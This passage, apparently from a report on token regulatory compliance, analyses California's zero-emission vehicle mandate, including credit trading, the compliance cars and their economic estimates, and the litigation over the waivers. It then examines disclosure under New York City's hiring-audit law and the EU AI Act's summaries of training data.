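The company can sell all 1,000 cars in Los Angeles and comply in all three states. Without the travel provision, it would need 1,700 cars, including 600 in New York and 100 in Oregon. The numbers match because the requirement and the credits both rise in proportion to the company's sales. A company that met its California quota with its own new cars therefore also met its quota in every other state that had one.

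This changes what we can learn from the sales map, because a compliance car didn't have to be on sale in every regulated state. Pinter found that carmakers often met their requirements with California sales alone.

For battery cars, the California Code of Regulations applied the travel provision to model years up to 2017. The change affected some companies earlier because they had chosen an optional scheme that required them to put extra electric cars into the other states for model years 2016 and 2017. In return, they needed fewer credits from plug-in hybrids there.

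InsideEVs' *EVs Popularity To Rise Outside California, Thanks To Arcane ZEV Rule* reports that Elise Keddie, who managed the mandate's implementation for CARB, said the end of the provision in effect doubled a manufacturer's obligation. She agreed that carmakers would sell more electric cars outside California as a result. Carmakers could also buy credits, and the northeastern states continued to pool theirs.

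The provision survived for hydrogen fuel-cell cars, which make electricity from hydrogen on board and emit only water. InsideEVs calculated that Toyota needed about 8,000 credits from zero-emission vehicles in 2018. Toyota's hydrogen car, the Mirai, earned four credits each, so about 2,000 of them would cover California and all the other states. InsideEVs thought this was a likely reason Toyota and Honda had begun to promote hydrogen cars in California. Hydrogen would have been a sensible way to minimise the number of cars needed, but the two companies may also have believed in the technology.

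### Saved and borrowed compliance

The actual rule was harsher than the invented example in the previous section, in which a carmaker could pay $5,000 per missing credit and owe nothing more. A company had two years to make up a shortfall, and after that it had to pay the penalty and still find the credits. Credits sold for less than $5,000, so paying the penalty made no sense while any were for sale. No carmaker paid it between 2009 and 2019. Only Jaguar Land Rover ran a deficit, in 2014, and it made this up the following year.

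Many companies bought credits instead. Tesla sold 83% of the credits traded from 2009 to 2017, while Toyota bought 37%, Ford 20% and Fiat Chrysler 14%. Regulators record how many credits are traded but not the price, so Pinter estimated prices from Tesla's reported revenue. The estimated prices fell by 40% to 60% between 2012 and 2017.

Toyota's purchases show how little of a company's compliance might come from its own car sales. In the year to August 2017, Toyota bought 35,200 credits from Tesla, according to InsideEVs. At four credits a car, that was equivalent to 8,800 Teslas. To earn as many credits with the RAV4 EV, at three credits each, Toyota would have needed to sell more than 11,700, almost six times as many as it ever did. At the prices Pinter estimated for the whole period, the credits would have cost between $53 million and $123 million, with the lower end more likely because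 prices were falling.

Other companies had more credits than they could use soon. Nissan needed 3,800 credits for 2017 and had banked 50,800, enough for 13 years at that rate. It sold 4,600 Leafs in California that year, when about 1,300 would have met its requirement. Credit balances rose rapidly across the industry. The combined balance of the six companies subject to the quota would have grown even if they had never traded credits.

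Token compliance is hard to detect here by looking for companies bunched at their quotas. Ford and Honda relied on purchases to stay in compliance, while Nissan built far more cars than it needed. In the simplest version of the cost model, each company would have built up to its quota and stopped. Once companies can save and trade credits, each can build a different number of cars, and the quota mainly constrains the industry as a whole over several years.

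Fiat's chief executive, Marchionne, had promised to sell only as many cars as he had to, but the 500e became the bestselling adapted car of its generation and accounted for about a third of all adapted cars sold. Fiat Chrysler also bought credits and later sold some, and InsideEVs described its 2017 credit balance as huge. Either Fiat abandoned Marchionne's policy, or the cars he "had to" sell included those needed to meet requirements in later years. The second explanation is plausible, because carmakers had known since 2012 that the rules would become much stricter in 2018.

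Pinter found that companies across the market also bought credits even when they already had large balances, and that those with larger balances tended to buy more. His explanation is that they faced different future costs and could not be sure that credits would be for sale when they needed them. A company that expected trouble building electric cars therefore had good reason to buy credits early.

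Critics object that companies with minimal electric-car programmes could accumulate credits and so defeat the mandate's aims. Companies earned most banked credits with real cars, but each credit lets a company sell fewer electric cars later, when the board expects the technology to be better and the market larger.

### The stricter rules after 2018

For model year 2018, CARB extended the quota to BMW, Daimler, Hyundai, Kia and Volkswagen. It also raised the requirement, which went from 4.5% in 2018 to 22% in 2025, according to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to the standard. Large carmakers could meet some of this with plug-in hybrids, but the minimum from zero-emission vehicles rose from 2% to 16%. A new formula replaced the old steps:

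credits per car = 0.01 × range on the city test in miles + 0.50

A car needed a range of at least 50 miles to qualify, and no car could earn more than four credits.

The 2016 Nissan Leaf had an official range of 107 miles, which InsideEVs converted to 160 on the city test. The formula gives it 0.01 × 160 + 0.50, or 2.1 credits, whereas the Leaf had earned three under the old steps. By 2017, the longest-range Tesla Model S had an official range of 315 miles, or roughly 440 on the test, which gives 4.9 credits before the cap reduces them to four.

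The short-range adapted cars lost even more. A 500e, with an official range of 87 miles, would have fallen from three credits to about 1.7. The formula still gave small batteries a slight advantage because every car received an extra half credit, so a car with seven times the minimum range earned only four times the minimum credits.

A carmaker could also meet part of the requirement without any electric cars. From 2018 to 2021, a company whose fleet beat the greenhouse gas standard could convert the surplus into ZEV credits. These could cover up to 50% of its requirement in 2018 and 2019, 40% in 2020 and 30% in 2021. In model year 2020, Honda was the only company to use this option. Its petrol cars and hybrids were fairly efficient, so the credits rewarded a real reduction in emissions, but the rule was meant to bring zero-emission cars to market.

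By 2021, nearly all the adapted cars were off the market. The theory in the previous section predicted that makers would withdraw token products when a rule weakened, but these cars disappeared after the rule became stricter. Lower credits had made each car less useful to its maker, and with the end of the travel provision, California sales no longer counted toward other states' requirements. Newer electric cars with longer ranges had also made the adapted ones hard to sell. A token product can therefore disappear either because its maker has stopped trying or because a better product has replaced it.

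By the end of 2017, GM had sold about 7,000 Spark EVs, starting with the 2014 model year, and about 23,000 of its replacement, the purpose-built Chevrolet Bolt. InsideEVs reported that GM sold 13,487 Bolts in California in 2017 and earned more than 52,000 credits, against a requirement of about 9,500 for 2018. Anyone who had judged GM's intentions by the Spark would have had to reconsider within a few years. Sales data can't show whether the Spark helped make the Bolt possible.

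### The mandate in court

CARB's next set of rules, Advanced Clean Cars II, would have made it hard to comply with a car like the 500e. It requires 35% of a carmaker's new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, with plug-in hybrids filling at most a fifth of the requirement. A battery car needs a range of at least 200 miles in mixed city and highway driving. For model years 2026 to 2029, carmakers must also design their battery cars so that at least 70% of them keep 70% of their range for ten years or 150,000 miles.

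CARB is not currently enforcing those quotas. California needs a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce its own vehicle standards, and the agency published its approval of these rules in January 2025. Congress then voted to cancel the approval under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority block recent agency rules. It also passed two resolutions against California's standards for trucks and other heavy vehicles, as Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) explains. President Trump signed all three resolutions on 12 June 2025.

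California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the Act does not apply to a waiver because a waiver is a decision on one state's request, not a general rule. They note in their complaint that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both reached the same conclusion, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. By late October 2026 the database listed no ruling on the main question. Much of the dispute had been over who could join the case. Three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers had asked to join on the federal government's side, and in July 2026 an appeals court held that they had a right to do so.

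Regulators have meanwhile stopped insisting on the quota. CARB (2025) told manufacturers that it would not implement the zero-emission requirement for model year 2026 but would still recognise the compliance value of qualifying cars they sold. Oregon's *Limited Enforcement Discretion and No Penalty Justification Advanced Clean Cars II Regulation* (Feldon, 2025) set out a policy of limited enforcement and no penalties for the same model year. Washington State paused parts of the rules until June 2026, according to its Department of Ecology's *Manufacturer guidance update*.

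The suspension may not be permanent. CARB's *Second Readoption of Emergency Amendment and Adoption of Vehicle Emissions Regulations* (2026) preserves the option to enforce Advanced Clean Cars II if a court finds the resolutions invalid. It also warns that companies that certify their vehicles only to the older emission standards do so at their own risk. CARB adopted these emergency rules partly because truck makers had argued in court that the older standards were "defunct" once newer ones had replaced them, which, if correct, might have left California with no enforceable standard.

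A separate case concerns California's older rules. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four waivers, including the one for Advanced Clean Cars I, which contained the 2018–2025 quotas. In September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw or correct its attempt to reclassify the waivers as rules, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). She thought California was likely to win. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, DieselNet reported.

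Carmakers now have to decide whether to treat the rollback as a lasting shift or a temporary opening, according to Healy's *Regulatory Rollbacks Complicate Car Co. Compliance Plans*, a lawyer's commentary from June 2026. A company that keeps selling electric cars in California may believe in them, or it may be collecting compliance value in case the states win.

It will be just as hard to tell why a company drops an electric model, because the federal government changed several things at once. It also made petrol cars easier to sell and electric cars more expensive to buy, as Shepardson (2026) notes in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. Those changes apply across the country, however, while the quotas applied only in certain states. If a carmaker withdraws a model from the regulated states but keeps selling it elsewhere, or if its electric sales fall much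 further in the regulated states than in similar states without the mandate, the loss of the quota becomes the more likely reason.

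## Economic estimates: what the minimal cars achieved

If Honda had never built the Fit EV, some of its buyers would have chosen a Nissan Leaf, and others would have bought a petrol car or kept their old one. Working out what the mandate achieved therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it.

Pinter and Armitage produced the most detailed estimate, covering model years 2009 to 2017. They built a model of the American car market, fitted it to actual sales, and changed the policy in the model to see what buyers and carmakers would do.

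### How the model works

The first part predicts what each household buys. A household can choose any new car on sale in its state that year, or none, and it picks whichever option has the highest value:

value = features + unexplained quality + personal taste − (a ÷ household income) × (price − subsidies)

The number a measures how much buyers care about price, and dividing it by income means that richer households care less about it. Unexplained quality is whatever makes a car sell better or worse than its features suggest. Pinter and Armitage chose the numbers that best matched vehicle registrations in the ten regulated states and the rest of the country, along with surveys of who bought electric cars.

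The second part covers carmakers. For each car sold in a state, a company earns:

profit per car = price + value of the credits − production cost

Pinter and Armitage could not observe production costs, so they inferred them from prices. They assumed that each company had chosen its most profitable prices given what its rivals charged, then calculated the costs that would make those prices the most profitable.

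They also assumed that a car has one price nationwide, which is roughly true. The average price paid for a 2016 Leaf, for example, varied little between cities inside and outside the regulated states. With a single national price, one state's policy can change what buyers pay in other states. Suppose a car earns its maker $6,000 in credits when sold in California and nothing when sold in Texas. The company wants more Californian sales, but it can only cut the price everywhere, so Texans get a discount too. If California gave its own buyers a $6,000 rebate instead, the company would have no such reason to cut the national price and might raise it.

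### The mandate against a subsidy

Pinter and Armitage used the model to simulate replacing the mandate with a subsidy for electric cars and a tax on all other new cars in the ten states. They set both so that the tax paid for the subsidy and buyers there bought as many electric cars each year as they actually had. This required a subsidy of roughly $7,000 to $11,000 on a Leaf, on top of existing subsidies, but a tax of no more than $126 on each taxed car.

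Under the subsidy, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) was $1.4 billion lower nationwide over the whole period. Carmakers were $570 million better off, leaving a net loss of about $830 million. The loss arose mainly because electric cars became more expensive outside the regulated states. When carmakers could also decide not to launch some models, consumers lost between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion, and carmakers gained between $420 million and $680 million. The environmental effects were small under either policy.

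This favours the mandate over a subsidy, but the mandate could still have been worse than doing nothing. Part of its advantage came from cheaper cars in states that had never adopted it, which California's regulators probably did not intend.

### How many models needed the mandate

To compare the mandate with no mandate, Pinter and Armitage had to model the decision to launch a car. A company launches an electric model if:

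profit up to 2017 + long-run benefit ≥ upfront cost

The profit includes credits and allows for any sales the new car takes from the company's other models. The long-run benefit covers later profits, lessons for the next electric car and anything the company can salvage when it withdraws the model. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, so Pinter and Armitage assumed it was the same percentage of the upfront cost for all ten cars adapted from petrol models.

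They could then work out a minimum for that percentage. In the model, the least profitable adapted car earned its maker $22 million by 2017 but cost at least $100 million to launch, so the company would have launched it only if it expected at least $78 million in later benefits, or 78% of the upfront cost. If companies could not tell in advance how much buyers would like their cars, the minimum falls to 53%.

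Next, they set the value of ZEV credits to zero and took the adapted cars off the market, starting with the worst sellers. At each stage they checked whether any company would do better by changing its decision. Whenever seven or more of the ten were gone, at least one of the missing cars would have been worth launching. So among the combinations they tested, at most six models depended on the mandate: the Mitsubishi i-MiEV, Honda Fit, Toyota RAV4, Mercedes B-Class, Kia Soul and smart fortwo. If the long-run benefit was more than 87% of the upfront cost, all ten could have appeared without any ZEV credits.

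The Fiat 500e, the best-known compliance car, is not among the six. This is hard to reconcile with Marchionne's claim that Fiat lost $14,000 on each one. The model assumes that Fiat chose its most profitable price, and a company doing that would not knowingly lose $14,000 on an extra car to earn ZEV credits worth $10,500 at most. The car's value in meeting federal fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards could explain some of the difference. Leard and McConnell, in *Interpreting Tradable Credit Prices in Overlapping Vehicle Regulations*, found that selling one more zero-emission car cost a carmaker substantially more than the price of a ZEV credit, because the car also made it easier to comply with those standards. Otherwise, either Marchionne was including money Fiat had already spent or the model is wrong about Fiat.

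A bigger problem with the estimate of six is that Pinter and Armitage kept the long-run benefit the same when they removed the mandate, though some of that benefit probably came from the mandate. A company that launched an electric car in 2013 was also preparing for the much higher quotas due in 2018. Without those quotas, launching the car would have been less worthwhile, and more than six models might have disappeared.

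### What the extra models were worth

The table shows the model's results when Pinter and Armitage removed the worst-selling adapted cars and kept all other prices the same. The last column shows the loss to consumers per car.

| Adapted models removed | Their US sales to the end of 2017 | Fall in national electric car sales | Loss to consumers | Loss per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 4 | 9,000 | 2.6% | $260 million | $29,000 |
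| Worst 6 | 20,000 | 5.6% | $500 million | $25,000 |
| All 10 | 72,000 | 19.9% | $1,710 million | $24,000 |

The first two rows are possible outcomes without a mandate, but the third is not, according to the model, because some companies would have launched their cars anyway.

Companies would have saved up to $260 million by not launching the cars that depended on the mandate. In every outcome that passed the test, consumers would have lost more than companies saved, so Pinter and Armitage concluded that the extra models did more good than harm. They rejected the common claim that the mandate had encouraged wasteful launches.

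But the loss per car looks far too high. It implies that someone who bought one of the worst six models would have been $25,000 worse off, on average, with their next choice. That is about the list price of a smart fortwo. One likely cause, which Pinter and Armitage acknowledged, is that some buyers in models of this type have a very strong, unexplained liking for each car. The buyers in their model also cared much less about the price of ordinary cars than other studies have found. If the true loss was $5,000 per car, the worst six models were worth only $100 million to consumers, and the companies' savings could easily have been larger.

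The estimated fall in sales is probably too high as well. The six worst sellers made up about 5.5% of all the electric cars sold, and removing them cut electric sales by 5.6%. So hardly anyone in the model who could no longer buy an electric Kia bought a Leaf instead, though in reality some people surely would have.

The environmental benefit was small mainly because there were so few cars. Pinter and Armitage assumed that each car would travel 150,000 miles and that a metric ton of carbon dioxide did $41 of damage. Over that distance, a petrol car that gets 30 miles per gallon emits about 44 tons, or $1,800 of damage. Replacing 20,000 of these petrol cars would therefore be worth at most $36 million, even if generating the electricity caused no emissions. This estimate leaves out smog, which was the mandate's original target.

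Models like this one are called structural because they start from what buyers and companies are trying to achieve. Economists can use them to test whether an explanation is consistent. For example, if all ten adapted cars had existed only for the credits, companies would have had to pass up profitable launches, and the model gives good reason to doubt that. The model is much weaker evidence of the cars' dollar value, and it can't establish that companies learned anything, because the long-run benefit is just the amount needed to make the launches look rational.

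### Why a redundant mandate might pay

Even the small environmental benefit may be overstated, because federal rules limit the average emissions of each company's new cars. Suppose a company sells 100 cars and may emit an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. If one of the cars is electric and counts as zero, the other 99 can average about 252.5 grams. Selling an electric car in Los Angeles to meet California's mandate therefore lets the company sell trucks in Texas that burn slightly more fuel. Total emissions stay the same as long as the federal limit is what constrains them.

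Linn (2023) estimated that, with the federal standards held fixed, tightening the mandate cost society at least $15,000 for each additional plug-in car and did not reduce emissions. The estimate appears in *Emissions Standards and Electric Vehicle Targets for Passenger Vehicles*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future.

Linn then dropped the assumption that the federal standards stay fixed. California usually acts first, and it set targets up to 2025 about a decade before the federal agencies finalized their standards for that year. The agencies treat the electric cars California requires as cars that will be sold anyway, which lowers the estimated cost of a stricter federal standard and makes the agencies more likely to adopt one. If the mandate led them to tighten fuel economy standards by 15%, it reduced emissions at a cost of $50 to $100 per ton, which is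 comparable to common estimates of the damage each ton causes.

Linn did not show that the agencies responded this way, and acknowledged that nobody can establish it definitively. The Trump administration weakened the federal standards in 2020 while California's targets were in place, so the effect depends on who is in charge. Linn studied the standards for 2022, when electric cars were much more common, and the early compliance cars were probably too few to change a federal cost estimate much. Still, a product that seems useless under today's rules can make stricter rules cheaper to adopt later.

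### Waste or training

Neither model measures what the industry learned, the benefit that supporters of the mandate tend to stress. They argue that even a compliance car trained engineers and suppliers and got some buyers used to electric driving. The less flattering view is that carmakers spent $100 million or more on each of several cars they had no intention of developing, which gave them time until batteries got cheaper.

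The cars that came next support both views. GM replaced the Spark, which had an 82-mile range, with the Bolt, which had almost three times that range. Honda's Fit also had an 82-mile range, but its successor, the electric Clarity, had a range of only 89 miles. Building a token car did not by itself lead to a better one. Pinter and Armitage also noted that companies typically did not upgrade the adapted cars while they were on sale. Companies trying to learn from the cars would be expected to upgrade them.

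There is better evidence that token compliance helped Tesla. According to its accounts, Tesla earned about $746 million from selling ZEV credits between late 2010 and September 2017. By comparison, it had spent $125 million developing its first car, the Roadster, and preparing to build it, and a purpose-built electric car costs about $1 billion to launch. Toyota, Ford and Fiat Chrysler made little effort on electric cars themselves, so they bought credits from Tesla, a rival that was investing heavily in the technology.

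It is harder to know whether Tesla needed the money. Even at the lowest list prices, its American sales of the Model S and Model X through 2017 come to almost $9 billion, so the ZEV credits were worth less than a tenth as much as the cars. But the credits were nearly all profit, and Tesla had received $166 million from them by September 2013, when it was much smaller. Tesla also benefited from the $7,500 federal tax credit for electric car buyers. If every American Tesla buyer claimed it, the tax credit was worth about $1.1 billion over the same years, more than the ZEV credits.

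### How much credit California can take

Some of the mandate's effects may have come long before the compliance cars. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000) looked for effects beyond the cars, such as patents and research partnerships. The number of American patents related to electric vehicles had been falling by about one a year before 1991. From 1992 to 1998 it rose by an average of 20 a year, according to Vergis and Mehta's summary in *Technology Innovation and Policy*. Funding for government programmes on electric and hybrid vehicles also grew, from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000.

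Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) reports a similar argument from Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher who has served on CARB's board. He accepts that the mandate did not create an immediate market but credits it with forcing carmakers to build prototypes and pushing governments to fund battery research.

The timing fits this argument, but other efforts to develop electric cars were under way in the same years. GM's electric car programme came before the mandate and helped to inspire it. In France, the state electricity company, carmakers and government researchers pledged to work towards 100,000 electric cars at about the time California adopted its rule. Vergis and Mehta also cite research suggesting that the mandate revived Japanese work on electric vehicles, but that government support and Toyota's leadership sustained the effort that produced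 the Prius hybrid. They conclude that these overlapping efforts make the mandate's separate contribution hard to determine.

More patents did not quickly lead to better electric cars, either. The Public Policy Institute of California concluded in 2007 that the mandate had done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of battery-electric technology. *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program* (McConnell, Leard and Kardos, 2019) was more positive. It found that progress had been slower and harder than regulators expected, but credited the mandate with encouraging early work on electrification and, later, with helping to bring electric cars to market at commercial scale. *Pushing New Technology into the Market* (McConnell and Leard, 2021), a shorter version of the same review, still described costs, technical progress and buyer demand as uncertain.

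Batteries are the main difficulty in explaining that later success. Their price fell by 80% between 2011 and 2018, after years of development for laptops and phones. In 1995 an expert panel had told CARB that lithium-ion batteries were about 15 years away, and the first Leafs arrived roughly on that schedule. California's mandate may have brought the date forward a little, but carmakers sold too few cars under it in the 1990s and 2000s to have caused most of the fall in price. Other regulations also played a part. Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards were a robust driver of zero-emission inventions.

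California officials have claimed a larger role. *California's Zero Emission Vehicle Action Plan* (Baroody, Eckerle and Bevan, 2020) noted that the state had about half of the American market for zero-emission vehicles and attributed this mainly to state policy, including the mandate. But Californians may have liked electric cars more, since Linn estimated that they would pay more for a plug-in car than people elsewhere would.

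In 2021 the California State Auditor criticised CARB for doing too little to measure what each of its transport programmes achieved. CARB then hired University of California researchers to investigate. In Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?*, the Berkeley team said the programmes had contributed to the growth of electric cars, but that it was unclear how much they had contributed, either together or individually. The programmes worked together, since the mandate increased supply, rebates increased demand, and both encouraged companies to install chargers. The team thought the auditor had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to separate their effects.

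One of its recommendations was to compare sales in California with sales in states that had different policies. This would help, but Pinter and Armitage's work suggests that the mandate affected every state. If it lowered the national price of a Leaf, it also increased sales in Texas, so comparing California with Texas would understate the mandate's effect. Californians' stronger preference for electric cars would bias the comparison the other way.

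## Document searches: disclosures on hiring tools and training data

California tracks every carmaker's credits, but New York City has no register of the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires. Checking whether employers publish them means searching company websites one at a time.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, ran such a search with 155 Cornell University students in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Most of the employers on their list had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers removed those based far from New York and drew a random sample of 391. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. They recorded anything that looked relevant, and the researchers then removed documents that were not.

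Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted the notice that tells candidates about the tool. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to satisfy the law. The 5% figure is probably too high for employers of this kind, because the list included companies whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search.

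The documents were also hard to find. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the material in a website footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file, often among unrelated legal notices. Posting an audit where almost no applicant will see it is a good example of token compliance, although the worst placements may break the law, which says the summary must be clear and conspicuous.

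### Why a missing audit proves little

An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied with the law but can't confirm that it hasn't. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, and they did not conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated tool. It may use one and have concluded that the law does not cover it, or it may never have heard of the law. It may even have paid for an audit and decided not to publish the results. Only some of these employers would be violating the law, and an outsider can't tell which ones from their websites.

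The trouble comes from how the city defined a covered tool. The rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that bases its decisions 40% on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references needs an audit. If it gave the score 30% and the interview 40% instead, it probably wouldn't. Nobody outside the company can see these weights, and many hiring managers could not put percentages on them.

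Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues described this discretion as "unfettered" in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). When Consumer Reports emailed employers on behalf of the Cornell team, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody checked these claims, though some were surely correct.

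One company replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This changed the company's conduct, but it may or may not have helped applicants, since human recruiters also discriminate and no law makes an employer publish an impact ratio for them.

A few employers made disclosures but suggested that the law did not apply to them. One posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Others said that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers a tool that is one of several factors in a decision if it counts for more than any other.

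### What the published audits left out

The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring. The 18 audits the Cornell team found included only 13 distinct reports, because some employers had posted their vendor's. American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8.

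There is good reason to doubt that these results were typical, though hiring tools may still be fairer than their critics think. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions and may have stopped using the tool in the city.

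An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 is legal under Local Law 144, but it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Testing is fairly cheap, but the cost of publishing the results rises with the size of the problem the law was meant to expose.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) put together a bigger collection, with 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They had searched periodically for about 18 months and spent hundreds of hours on it. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law. Employers tended to post each year's audit at the same web address as the last one,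 which erased the old results. The team had to leave out one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

Many of these audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that can change the result. In an invented example, 300 men and 300 women state their sex, and a tool selects 150 of the men and 126 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio for women is 0.84. Another 400 applicants, half of them women, leave the question blank. The tool selects 100 of those men and 60 of those women. With everyone counted, the rates are 50% and 37.2%, and the ratio falls to about 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audited tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule when people missing from the data were considered.

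Some of the gaps are legitimate. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people means little. The Cornell team found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

The required measure can also fail to reflect how an employer uses a tool. For tools that score applicants, an audit compares how often each group scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 5%. The choice of cut-off can change which group appears to be favored. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal.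 The estimates were imprecise, and differences in the groups' qualifications may explain part of the pattern. Still, an accurate audit at any one of these cut-offs would have been misleading about the other two.

### The regulator's search

The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved issues such as audit quality, auditor independence and whether the results were properly made public.

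The choice of companies matters more than the gap between one and 17. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took all 32 from lists published by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had already posted an audit. The department was therefore checking employers that had made some effort, and an employer that posted nothing was unlikely to attract its attention. An employer with a mediocre audit might reasonably conclude that it was safer not to publish it.

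The department mostly waited for complaints, which hardly ever came. To check whether this meant that applicants were satisfied, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know it screened them. According to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department had the most trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

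The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, so it may never be clear how many were real. A regulator that looks only at employers with published audits would see no widespread non-compliance even if it existed, which weakens the department's defence.

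Enforcement may be changing. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which might show how employers actually use the tools, as website searches can't.

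### Europe's training-data summaries

The EU gave AI companies less freedom to choose their own format. The training-content summaries that the AI Act requires must follow a six-page template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The template covers public and private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic (computer-generated) data, as well as the provider's steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content. It is meant partly to help people such as authors and photographers enforce their rights.

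In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries with search engines and AI chatbots, then checked the providers' model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them. A wider search, using an index of open-source models, had found four by January 2026. These came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; the Swiss AI Initiative; SpeakLeash, an open collaboration working on Polish; and Bria AI, which trains its image model on licensed data. The researchers also included a file that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but was not labelled as the required summary.

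The law's timetable makes the missing summaries less damning. The duty took effect in August 2025, but models released before then have until August 2027, and the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Google and OpenAI also told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. But several big providers had released updated models since August 2025, and the template had been public for about six months. The January search shows what companies did when they had a legal duty but no immediate prospect of a fine, and it can't show how they responded once fines became possible.

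To judge the documents they did find, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 separate measures. A field that asks for the provider's name and contact details, for example, became two measures. An evaluator scores each measure 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. A provider that gets 0.5 on a measure with a weight of 2 and 1 on a measure with a weight of 1 earns two points out of three. The total excludes measures that don't apply, such as details of synthetic data when the provider used none.

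Each measure falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. The researchers calculated both scores for each of eight parts of the document, then averaged each score across the parts.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness | Usefulness, plain average of the parts |
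|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | 94.5% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | 83.5% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | 69.8% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | 30.3% |

The last column is there because the published totals don't quite follow from the scores for each part. A plain average puts Bielik well ahead of SmolLM3 on usefulness, but the official totals put it well behind. The ranking in the middle of the table therefore means little, though Phi-4 comes last by a long way on any calculation.

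Microsoft's file looks like token compliance. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. The section on users' data was missing. But Microsoft first released Phi-4 in late 2024, so it probably didn't have to publish a summary until 2027, and the file may have been a voluntary document that used the template's structure. Blankvoort and colleagues were also unsure about this.

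Bria scored well partly because the template requires relatively little of a company that uses only licensed data. The researchers also treated optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers for going further, so a company could lose points while doing everything the law requires. Correctness is one of the six qualities, but evaluators working from a public document can't check its contents against the training data.

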